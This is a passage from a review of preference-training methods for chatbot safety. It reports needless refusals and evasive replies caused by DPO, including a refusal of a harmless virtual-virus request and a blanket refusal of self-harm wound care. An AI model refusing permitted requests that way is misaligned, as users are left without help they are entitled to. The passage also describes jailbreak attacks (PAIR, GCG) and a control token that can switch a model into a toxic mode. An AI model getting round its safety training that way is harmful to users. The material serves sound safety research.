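| Llama2 (7B) | Under 2% | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.31 → 17.01 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
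| Llama3 (8B) | Under 2% | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.27 → 19.93 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | Under 2% | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.84 → 18.32 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

These drops are large given that the training contained no text in 16 of the 17 languages. Earlier studies had found that English training against dangerous requests carried over poorly to other languages. Training against abusive wording seems to carry over better, probably because the same parts of the network respond to abuse in several languages.

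The tuned models sometimes avoided abuse by changing the kind of text they were writing. When an English prompt threatened to kill gay people, mGPT continued the threat before DPO. After DPO, it turned the sentence into a quotation from a press release about coming together. This change removes the abuse, but a chatbot would need to respond to the threat.

Fluency fell in all six models, with perplexity rising by 13% to 37%. Variety also fell in the Llama models and especially in Aya-23, whose continuations repeated the same word pairs more often. Li, Yong and Bach checked general ability only in the larger BLOOM model, whose scores on three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese changed by less than one percentage point.

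Toxicity fell less in the larger models. Li, Yong and Bach think the likely reason is that they trained all the parameters of the two smallest models but used QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA, for the others. The two fully trained models also lost the most fluency, as measured by perplexity, which fits this explanation. A higher learning rate likewise reduced toxicity further and made the text less fluent. But size and training method changed together, so their effects cannot be separated in this comparison. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), which introduced another multilingual set of prompts, found that larger base models within a family produced more toxic text, so size also affects how toxic a model is before preference training.

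The benefit was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which have the least text in mGPT's pre-training data. It was largest in languages closely related to English or sharing much of its vocabulary, such as Dutch, Spanish and French. Li, Yong and Bach could partly predict the benefit from how similarly mGPT represents a sentence and its English translation. They gave the model 200 translated pairs and checked how often the English sentence with the closest internal representation was the correct translation. Languages with more correct matches had larger reductions in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73.

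Perspective doesn't cover languages with very little training data, so the experiment left out the languages where English pairs would probably help least. Comparisons between languages are also uncertain because Perspective's scores aren't consistent across them. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the same harmless English prompts score as more toxic after translation into some languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective overrates the toxicity of German text. Before-and-after comparisons within one language are safer, though inflated scores could still distort the size of the drop in toxicity.

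### A test from 2026

A more recent test had similar results for abuse and less favourable ones for dangerous requests. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 chatbots that other developers had modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They then applied DPO with pairs in which the chosen reply refused a dangerous request and the rejected reply complied. Depending on the run, the pairs were in English only, in six widely used European languages, in all twelve languages of the study, or in all twelve except English.

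Two safety classifiers labelled the output instead of Perspective, with GPT-4o-mini as the tiebreaker. On RTP-LX and PolygloToxicityPrompts, DPO reduced the share of harmful continuations from about 20% to below 5% in every setup. Preference pairs about refusing requests therefore also reduced toxic continuations, even when all the pairs were in English.

After English-only training, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of dangerous requests in English but 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all twelve languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.5%. The 8B model had low harm scores after English-only training, but it often replied in the wrong language. The share of replies in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A safety classifier would not have detected this, and Krasnodębska and colleagues argue that researchers should measure harmfulness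 and reply language together.

The 70B model is much larger than the others in this section, but Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and its refusals were removed before DPO, which made its output unusually easy to improve. Current commercial chatbots already refuse most abusive requests, so DPO would probably improve them less.

### Adversarial DPO for dialogue

Chatbots also have to stay useful while avoiding abusive replies. In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) found that plain DPO made a dialogue model evasive, with frequent replies such as "I don't know". Their variant uses deliberately toxic replies as clearer examples of what the model should avoid.

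The model itself generates the toxic replies. During supervised fine-tuning, Kim and Lee trained Llama2-7B on ordinary conversations and on about 8,000 in which crowd workers had provoked a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They added a special marker, called a control token, to the unsafe conversations, and the model learned to write toxic replies when the token was present, using the same parameters as for its normal replies.

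To build the training data, Kim and Lee gave the model a conversation and had it write two normal replies and one toxic reply with the marker switched on. A larger chatbot, Llama2-13B-chat, picked the better of the normal replies, so each example contained a chosen, a rejected and a toxic reply. They reasoned that a model learns more from toxic replies it might write itself than from insults in somebody else's style.

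The loss adds a second gap to the usual one:

loss = −log σ(β [log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] + γ [log π(chosen)/π_tox(chosen) − log π(toxic)/π_tox(toxic)])

The first bracket is ordinary DPO. In the second, the toxic reply replaces the rejected one, and the reference is π_tox, a frozen copy of the model with the toxic marker switched on. This bracket grows as the chatbot makes the chosen reply more likely, and the toxic reply less likely, than π_tox does. γ sets the weight of this bracket. The best results came with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, while ordinary DPO did best with β = 0.9.

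Kim and Lee tested the models on 772 conversations designed to provoke unsafe replies and on a set of ordinary conversations. GPT-4, rather than a toxicity classifier, judged whether each reply was coherent, evasive or toxic.

| Model | Provocation: coherent | Provocation: evasive | Provocation: toxic | Ordinary: coherent | Ordinary: evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without toxic data | 86.0% | 35.1% | 4.7% | 91.3% | 9.4% |
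| The same, then plain DPO | 91.5% | 56.0% | 0.1% | 81.5% | 23.7% |
| Fine-tuned with toxic data | 73.8% | 31.7% | 13.3% | 98.5% | 2.2% |
| The same, then plain DPO | 89.8% | 41.5% | 0.2% | 87.7% | 10.9% |
| The same, then adversarial DPO | 92.6% | 33.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 2.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which share a starting model. Adversarial DPO kept the chatbot coherent and direct in ordinary conversation, where plain DPO made about one reply in nine evasive. But it was less effective against toxicity. On the provoking conversations, it left about nine toxic replies out of 772, while plain DPO left one or two. (Kim and Lee write that every toxicity rate fell below 1%, but their results table gives 1.2%.)

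Their explanation for the evasiveness is that ordinary preference labels mix many criteria. A bland reply lets the model safely do moderately well on all of them, whereas a toxic example makes one criterion explicit. This is plausible, but the comparison depends on single training runs and on GPT-4's judgement. GPT-4's ratings matched those of three human raters moderately well on a sample of 300 replies, but the match was weakest on evasiveness, where the two methods differ most clearly.

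Fine-tuning on the toxic data raised the toxicity rate from 4.7% to 13.3% even without the marker, and adversarial DPO then had to reverse that increase. Someone who discovers the marker might also be able to switch the toxic mode back on. Kim and Lee recommend monitoring such a model's output closely before releasing it.

### What a toxicity classifier misses

Plain DPO would have scored very well on a toxicity classifier in Kim and Lee's experiment. Evasive replies such as "I don't understand" contain nothing offensive, so the classifier would detect the drop in abuse but not the loss of helpfulness. Perplexity wouldn't reveal that loss either, because evasive replies can be fluent.

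Perspective can also miss polite manipulation. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, built it to find rudeness that is likely to make people leave a discussion, but a manipulative chatbot is courteous and tries to keep the user talking. None of the scores above therefore show whether DPO reduced psychological toxicity.

Perspective also scores each sentence without the surrounding conversation. "You should have thought of that earlier" gets the same score whether it is friendly teasing between colleagues or a cruel reply to someone who has just been bereaved. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and describes several errors that follow from this. Perspective misses implicit hate speech that depends on background knowledge, penalises slurs that a group has reclaimed, and treats some replies that oppose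 hate as hateful. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its scores agreed poorly with human judgements of incivility, whatever threshold the researchers chose.

Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text. This is enough for a 20-token continuation but covers only the opening of a typical chatbot reply, so a hostile remark later in the reply would not affect the score.

Perspective's bias against African American English could affect training as well as measurement. If a developer used Perspective's scores to choose between replies, the chatbot could learn to avoid the dialect. Its toxicity score would then improve even though it served some users less well.

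Perspective is also less reliable on model-generated text, which is what these experiments score. When three of RealToxicityPrompts' creators judged samples of 100 texts, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output. The correlation between their judgements and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

Researchers disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real body of text. The score also doesn't measure severity, so a drop from 0.453 to 0.208 is a substantial improvement on this scale but doesn't mean the text became half as abusive.

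Training data and test classifiers can also miss the same kinds of abuse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the detector that steered GPT-2 towards abuse to produce the rejected replies was trained on labelled comments published by Jigsaw, and Jigsaw's classifier then scored the tuned model. The experiment shows that DPO moved the model away from abuse as Jigsaw's labels define it. Any abuse those labels miss would be absent from both the rejected replies and the final score. Yang and colleagues used Detoxify for scoring instead, which makes the result less dependent on one classifier, but they kept the same training pairs.

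### The end of Perspective API

Perspective's scores have also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, warn that Jigsaw often retrains the tool, so comparing new scores with older published ones may lead to wrong conclusions. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark. This matters less for the DPO studies above if they scored both versions of a model at about the same time, but it makes their absolute figures hard to compare with those from other years.

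Jigsaw is closing Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for higher usage limits after February 2026.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts so that researchers can continue to study how the tool behaved, but these scores will not help evaluate a new model's output. From 2027, researchers who want to compare a new chatbot with the ones tested here will have to score both the new chatbot's output and the older models' continuations with another classifier.

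## Experiments on dangerous requests and needless refusals

Toxicity classifiers score only wording, so researchers who study dangerous requests usually use a language model to judge whether a reply gave real help. They also need different training data, because the more useful of two replies can also be the more dangerous one, and a single "better" label cannot record both.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

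In BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets from researchers at Peking University, labellers judged separately which of two replies was more helpful and which was less harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF also labels each reply as safe or unsafe, which shows whether the less harmful reply was itself safe. A widely used version, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries.

In an invented entry, a user asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing.

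| Label | Reply A: names a type of monitoring app and explains how to hide it | Reply B: declines, and offers to help him raise his worries with her |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful | Yes | No |
| Less harmful | No | Yes |
| Safe | No | Yes |

Reply A answers the question, so a labeller who considers only helpfulness will prefer it, and plain DPO on that label trains the chatbot to help with stalking. Using only the harmlessness label fixes this entry, but when both replies are safe, a labeller looking for the less harmful reply may well pick the more cautious one, which trains the chatbot to be needlessly cautious.

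### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use the safety labels to correct the helpfulness labels before training. Their method applies one of three rules to each pair:

- If the more helpful reply is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful reply is unsafe and the other is safe, the two replies swap places.
- If both replies are unsafe, the pair drops out of the dataset.

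Ordinary DPO then runs on the remaining pairs. The last rule stops DPO from rewarding the less bad of two bad replies. Pairs of two safe replies keep their helpfulness label, so the chatbot can still learn which safe reply is more useful.

SafeDPO also adds a safety margin, Δ, to pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe reply. If "gap" stands for the log-ratio of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected reply, as in the DPO loss, the loss for such a pair is

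loss = −log σ(β × gap − Δ)

The margin makes the loss behave as if the chatbot favoured the preferred reply less than it does, so training continues to separate the two replies for longer. The table compares plain DPO and SafeDPO on the invented entry, with β = 0.1. The weight is the σ term in the gradient.

| Quantity | Plain DPO on the helpfulness label | SafeDPO, Δ = 0 | SafeDPO, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
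| Chosen reply | A (hidden app) | B (declines) | B (declines) |
| Loss before training | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.127 |
| Weight before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weight once the gap reaches 18 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

Plain DPO and SafeDPO without a margin push the model equally hard in opposite directions. When SafeDPO includes the margin, the weight doesn't fall to 0.14 until the gap reaches 38.

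### What the SafeDPO proof covers

Kim and colleagues start from the strict goal of maximising the helpfulness reward, minus the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, while never producing an unsafe reply. Safe RLHF, an earlier reinforcement learning method for the same problem, relaxes this goal. It trains one network to score helpfulness and another, called the cost model, to score harm, then limits the average harm, which still permits some unsafe replies.

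The proof keeps the strict goal by giving every unsafe reply a reward of minus infinity. The best model multiplies each reply's probability by exp(reward/β), which is zero for an unsafe reply, so it never produces one. Under this reward, a safe reply always beats an unsafe one, and safe replies are still ranked by people's helpfulness preferences. The swapped and filtered dataset therefore contains the comparisons that this reward would generate, and DPO can train on it without a reward model or a cost model.

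The argument assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model already assigns safe replies at least some fixed total probability. Without this, the optimal model would have no replies left to produce. The argument also depends on correct safety labels and on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to a model that reaches the optimum of the loss, not to the trained chatbot. A real network never assigns a reply a probability of exactly zero, and one pass through 27,000 pairs leaves it well short of any optimum.

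An earlier version by Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), also titled *SafeDPO*, kept pairs in which both replies were unsafe. Both replies then have a reward of minus infinity, so the difference between their rewards is undefined, and dropping the pair fits the proof better.

*BSO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that the margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged, which is compatible with this objection. The gap between a safe and an unsafe reply is already infinite at the optimum, so subtracting 2 makes no difference. Short of the optimum, the margin does change what the chatbot learns.

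In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and used the result as the reference model. They compared SafeDPO with DPO trained on the helpfulness labels, DPO trained on the harmlessness labels, Safe RLHF, and SACPO, a two-stage method that trains for helpfulness first and safety second. Another baseline only removed pairs whose preferred reply was unsafe. They report that SafeDPO made the chatbot substantially safer and kept its helpfulness competitive, and that the method worked on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They conclude that removing pairs with an unsafe preferred reply is not enough and that the chatbot has to train against the unsafe replies.

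### Weighing one aim against another

SafeDPO treats safety as a strict condition, so no amount of usefulness can make up for an unsafe reply. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, let developers choose an exchange rate instead. Their method, multi-objective DPO, gives helpfulness a weight w between 0 and 1 and harmlessness the remaining 1 − w. It first trains a reward model on the harmlessness labels. It then trains the chatbot on the helpfulness labels with the loss

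loss = −log σ((β/w) × gap − ((1 − w)/w) × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

where s is the harmlessness score from the reward model. Suppose that in the invented entry, Reply A is 2 points ahead on helpfulness and 4 points behind on harmlessness. The combined reward for A, compared with B, is then 2w − 4(1 − w).

| Weight on helpfulness (w) | Combined reward of A minus B | Reply that the best model favours, relative to the reference model |
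|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | B (declines) |
| 0.67 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | A (hidden app) |

The second term of the loss produces this trade-off. At w = 0.5, if a labeller picks A as more helpful, the harmlessness difference adds 4 inside σ. The loss is then only 0.018 before training, and the pair hardly moves the chatbot towards A. If another labeller picks B, the same term subtracts 4, the loss starts at about 4, and the pair pushes the chatbot strongly towards B.

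With multi-objective DPO, developers can train a series of chatbots that weight aims differently and pick one for each purpose. Zhou and colleagues did this on 10,000 BeaverTails entries and compared the resulting trade-offs with those from reinforcement learning on several reward models, from mixing two DPO losses, and from averaging the parameters of two DPO models. Multi-objective DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning and needed about a third of the computing. Weighting suits aims that trade off, such as warmth and brevity, and researchers have since applied the method to therapy-style replies. For requests about stalking or poisoning, a developer probably does not want to trade safety against other aims at all.

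Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) describe a method between the two approaches in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They combine reward and cost into a new score, use it to relabel the pairs, and adjust the weight on cost to meet a chosen safety limit. They report higher rewards than a Safe RLHF method under the same limit.

### Learning from rejected replies only

Distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O) avoids rewarding useful but dangerous replies by training without chosen replies, so labellers mark only harmful ones. During training, the chatbot writes several replies to the same prompt, and their average log-ratio replaces the chosen reply's log-ratio in the loss. Minimising this loss makes the labelled harmful reply less likely relative to the chatbot's own replies.

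Training that only lowers the probability of harmful text can ruin a model's language. Using the chatbot's own replies as preferred examples shifts the lost probability towards sensible text. The method suits a chatbot that already answers well most of the time. If many of its replies are harmful or evasive, the preferred examples will contain those faults too.

### Balanced DPO

The methods above change which reply counts as better. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine how well a model learns from the preferred and rejected replies in each pair. Safe replies to dangerous requests are often short and formulaic, while unsafe ones are varied and detailed. The researchers suspected that a model would overfit to one kind of reply, memorising particular examples without learning why people prefer one kind to the other.

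Zhao and colleagues measured this with mutual information, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the reply. They tested two 7-billion-parameter chatbots on 20,000 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, and in many pairs the two replies had different scores. The safe reply usually scored higher for dangerous requests, while the worse reply usually scored higher for harmless ones. They call the score "comprehension", but it measures predictability, and a stock refusal can be very predictable even if the model has understood nothing.

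They then split the data into a half with small differences in score and a half with large differences, and ran ordinary DPO on each. The chatbots fitted the half with large differences better, with a wider gap between chosen and rejected replies, but behaved less safely afterwards. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, training on the half with small differences gave safety scores 1.28 points higher on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful instructions, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts of another test, XSTest.

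Balanced DPO keeps all the pairs and multiplies each log-ratio in the loss by a weight:

weight of chosen = 2 × I(rejected)^α / (I(chosen)^α + I(rejected)^α)

weight of rejected = 2 × I(chosen)^α / (I(chosen)^α + I(rejected)^α)

The reply with the higher score gets the lower weight. Zhao and colleagues set α to 1.5, so when the chosen reply has twice the score of the rejected one, the chosen reply gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected reply gets 1.48. A further scaling factor keeps the overall strength of each training step the same as in ordinary DPO.

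Zhao and colleagues tested three chatbots with direct harmful requests from StrongREJECT and with an attack called PAIR. In PAIR, another language model rewrites a request up to 20 times to get past the chatbot's safety training. The table gives the percentage of outcomes that a language model judged safe.

| Method | Qwen2-7B: direct | Qwen2-7B: PAIR | Mistral-7B: direct | Mistral-7B: PAIR | Vicuna-7B: direct | Vicuna-7B: PAIR |
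|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80.5 | 58 | 47.1 | 32 | 67.5 | 44 |
| DPO | 84.0 | 76 | 70.3 | 72 | 78.9 | 56 |
| SafeDPO | 86.5 | 68 | 72.2 | 78 | 80.5 | 52 |
| Balanced DPO | 92.0 | 80 | 73.5 | 80 | 85.6 | 58 |

Balanced DPO had the best score in every column, but some of its leads are tiny. The PAIR test used 50 requests, so a two-point lead is one request. Balanced DPO had a clearer advantage against GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request. On Mistral, DPO lowered the safety score against GCG from 77.0% to 65.3% and SafeDPO lowered it to 46.7%, while Balanced DPO raised it to 81.8%. A chatbot can therefore become better at refusing plain requests but worse at resisting an attack.

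General ability changed little. Qwen2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 71.2% to 72.7%. Mistral lost about four points on a test of helpful, honest and harmless choices, and more under DPO and SafeDPO. The method added 0.4 hours to a training run of 1.5 hours.

### How researchers measure needless refusals

All of these safety scores count a refusal as a success. A chatbot that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would score 100%. Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so their results don't show whether Balanced DPO made the chatbots refuse too often.

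XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and a chatbot should answer all of them. OR-Bench has about 81,000 such prompts in ten categories, including violence, harassment and self-harm. Researchers often use its "hard" subset of 1,320. In both tests, the score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the chatbot refuses, so lower is better.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) measured harm, needless refusals and helpfulness together in *Suan*. They took eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. They first fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with example replies, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, identity policy optimisation (IPO), SafeDPO or their own method, Suan. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. For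 helpfulness, a model judge scored replies to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5.

| Training | Harmful replies (HarmBench) | Needless refusals (XSTest) | Needless refusals (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| Then DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| Then IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Then SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
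| Then Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbots then refused between a quarter and a third of the harmless prompts. Razin and colleagues found that refusals fell instead, but most of their preference pairs contained two refusals. PKU-SafeRLHF has many pairs that contrast a safe reply with an unsafe one, and a model can fit those pairs by refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

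One OR-Bench prompt is a request for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The DPO version of Mistral refused, calling this illegal, and repeated the refusal word for word. The SafeDPO version replied that such a virus was impossible. The Suan version gave a plan that included testing the program on an isolated machine.

### Suan's diagnosis and fix

Cherednichenko and Klypa argue that training rarely reaches the optimum described in the DPO proofs, so the size of each training step matters more than the final solution. Plain DPO measures progress relative to the reference model and ignores how likely the chatbot currently is to give each reply, so it can keep adjusting the chatbot on a pair it already gets right. They also argue that the DPO loss is a poor substitute for the KL penalty in RLHF. Some of the theory, they add, assumes that the reference model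 generated the replies in the dataset, which is often untrue.

Their loss has two parts:

preference part = −log σ(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) + τ)

drift part = β × the sum, over both replies, of log cosh(½ log π(y)/π_ref(y))

The preference part compares the current probabilities of the two replies directly. The constant τ, set to 1, adds a small offset in the chatbot's favour, so the training pressure fades soon after the chosen reply becomes more likely than the rejected one. SafeDPO's margin has the opposite effect and maintains the pressure. The drift part grows when either reply becomes much more or much less likely than it was under the reference model, which counteracts likelihood displacement. Its effect on training has an upper limit, so it cannot overwhelm the preference part when the drift is large.

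The difference shows up in a pair where the rejected reply starts out about seven times as likely as the chosen one, a gap of 2 in log-probability. If training shifts this gap by 5 in the chosen reply's favour, the chosen reply becomes about 20 times as likely as the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the DPO weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.38, while Suan's falls from 0.73 to 0.02. DPO would therefore continue to train almost as hard on a pair the chatbot has already learned.

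Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, led to far fewer harmful replies than supervised fine-tuning alone, but somewhat more needless refusals. Compared with DPO, it reduced needless refusals but increased harmful replies. Across four tests of harmful requests on eight models, Suan gave more harmful replies than DPO in 31 of the 32 comparisons, and its average rate on HarmBench was more than twice as high. So although they say that Suan improves safety and reduces needless refusals at the same time, it didn't do both when compared with either fine-tuning or DPO. They caution that some of the low rates in their tables come from models whose writing had deteriorated so badly that the safety score means little. Even so, a developer who chooses Suan over DPO probably gives up some safety for far fewer needless refusals.

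The comparison also favours Suan because its settings came from tests on Llama 3.1 that used three of the benchmarks in the final comparison, while the other methods ran with their published defaults. Cherednichenko and Klypa partly addressed this in a separate test on Llama 3.1, which gave DPO, SafeDPO and Suan the same range of β values. Suan remained ahead on needless refusals and helpfulness throughout. They did not test resistance to attacks such as PAIR.

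SafeDPO barely affected general ability in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but in Cherednichenko and Klypa's it reduced Gemma 2's helpfulness from 4.37 to 2.13 and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 64.3% to 33.2%. Zhao and colleagues started from finished chatbots and used a low learning rate, while Cherednichenko and Klypa started from base models and trained small added matrices with a learning rate at least 40 times higher. High rates are normal for that kind of training, but the settings may still account for some of the damage.

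### Harmless prompts in the training pairs

A direct way to discourage needless refusals is to include harmless prompts in the preference data. If helpful answers to these prompts are preferred to refusals often enough, the chatbot can learn to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless prompts with 10,000 dangerous ones. They kept the original preferences for the harmless prompts and paired a safe chosen reply with an unsafe rejected one for the dangerous prompts.

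This mixture may have helped to preserve general ability, but every method in the comparison used it, so the experiment cannot show what the harmless prompts contributed. Testing that would require training the same chatbot with and without those prompts, then scoring both versions on the harmless part of XSTest.

The kind of harmless prompt probably matters as well. A request for a cake recipe does little to help the chatbot learn to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, because it looks nothing like a dangerous request. A question about which household cleaners are unsafe to mix is more useful, since a cautious chatbot might refuse it and a parent might need the answer.

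### Comparisons with fine-tuning and RLHF

The supervised fine-tuning in Cherednichenko and Klypa's table used general instructions, so its 39.6% rate of harmful replies is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning on safe examples works. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) makes a closer comparison by training a small add-on for an existing model, with replies from a safer version of that model as the good examples. Supervised fine-tuning on these replies kept the text fluent but gave limited safety gains. DPO, with the original model's replies as the rejected ones, improved safety but made the writing worse. Fine-tuning followed by DPO produced replies that were both fluent and safe.

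This agrees with the usual order of training, and with Razin and colleagues' finding that adding a fine-tuning term to the loss can help stop the chosen reply from becoming less likely.

Kim and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Liu, Zheng and Sun all concluded that their DPO-based methods matched or beat RLHF with less computing power. However, each team was testing its own method, and a developer with plenty of computing power might tune Safe RLHF more carefully than a rival research team would.

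### When a user mentions self-harm

Suppose a user writes, "I cut myself last night and it's deeper than usual. How do I clean it?" A good reply would explain how to clean and cover the wound and which signs mean it needs urgent care. It would also ask whether she is safe now and tell her where to get support. A blanket refusal gives her none of this, and it may teach her that the subject is forbidden, so that she doesn't raise it again with the chatbot or anyone else.

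The refusal would get full marks on a test that counts only harmful replies. Safety labels can also favour needless refusals. If a labeller judges by topic and marks any practical detail about self-harm as unsafe, SafeDPO will swap the pair and train the chatbot towards the refusal, however helpful the other reply was. If the labeller judges by the likely effect on the user and marks both replies as safe, SafeDPO follows the helpfulness label, and the chatbot learns to give the wound advice.

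OR-Bench could help detect this problem because it has a self-harm category. But Cherednichenko and Klypa report only an overall refusal rate, which was 31.7% for DPO, and the rate for prompts like hers could be much higher or lower. A developer preparing a chatbot for people in distress would need to know that rate, and would also need training pairs in which a careful answer about self-harm is preferred to a refusal.

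## Studies of what changes inside the model

A chatbot that has stopped insulting people may have lost the ability to write insults, or it may still have that ability and rarely use it. Which of these is true affects how long the improvement is likely to last, but researchers cannot tell by scoring the chatbot's replies. They have therefore compared the same model's parameters and internal calculations before and after DPO. Most of this research is on small models and abusive wording.

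### How a model arrives at its next word

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, of which GPT-2 medium has 24. For each token, the model keeps an internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the state with the vector for each token in its vocabulary. The more closely a token's vector matches the state, the higher the probability the model gives that token of coming next.

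Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two vectors. The first, k, determines which states activate the neuron. The second, v, is what the neuron adds to the state. If x is the state that reaches the neurons, together they add

sum over all neurons of f(k · x) × v

where f is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values close to zero. The result of f(k · x) is the neuron's activation. If the activation is positive and v resembles the vectors for certain words, the neuron makes those words more likely.

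To find the neurons involved in abuse, researchers first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the model's internal state by one learned vector to get a toxicity score. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and it correctly classified 94% of held-out comments. Li, Yong and Bach also reached 94% with a similar probe, but about 90% of their comments were non-toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would have scored about 90%.

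A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies abuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes a check called steering, in which researchers add the probe's vector to the model's internal state, or subtract it, while the model is writing. If the model's behaviour changes consistently, the vector probably represents something that influences the output. Yang and colleagues found that subtracting the vector reduced toxicity in all four of their models, though less than DPO did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was a little under two-thirds of DPO's.

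### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons in GPT-2 whose value vectors (v) were most similar to the toxicity probe's vector. Some of these neurons promote swear words, and others promote insults such as "idiots" or "hypocritical". After DPO, the model's parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic neurons had changed as little as the rest.

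Even so, these neurons were much less active when the tuned model continued the challenge prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Their k vectors had barely changed, so the difference came from the state that reached them. Lee and colleagues found that this state had shifted consistently away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. They traced the shift to tiny changes in many neurons in earlier layers.

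Most of those earlier neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation rather than exactly zero. DPO moved many of their v vectors slightly towards the toxic region, and the negative activation turns this into a push away from it. For example, if v moves 0.02 towards the region and the activation is −0.1, the neuron pushes the state 0.002 away. Each push is negligible alone, but thousands of them add up.

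According to this account, DPO suppresses abusive output but leaves in place the parts of the model that produce it. That would also explain why DPO did so little damage to GPT-2's ordinary English. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the reference model makes the changes small and widespread. They did not test this by varying the penalty, and a short training run could also leave the parameters close to their starting values.

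A consistent shift fits the explanation of likelihood displacement. In that explanation, a DPO step on two one-word answers moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two words' vectors. *MetaSteer* (2026) also approximates DPO's effect on the state as a move in a single direction. The derivation for likelihood displacement covers only one pair of words, but in whole replies the words differ from one position to the next.

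### Small shifts across the whole network

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons account for. Using activation patching, they recorded each neuron's average activation in the tuned model across the 1,199 challenge prompts, then fixed a chosen set of neurons in the original model at those averages and measured toxicity again. If the toxic neurons were responsible for the improvement, patching them alone should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did.

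| Average toxicity | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four groups of neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's effect from the 256 neurons | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

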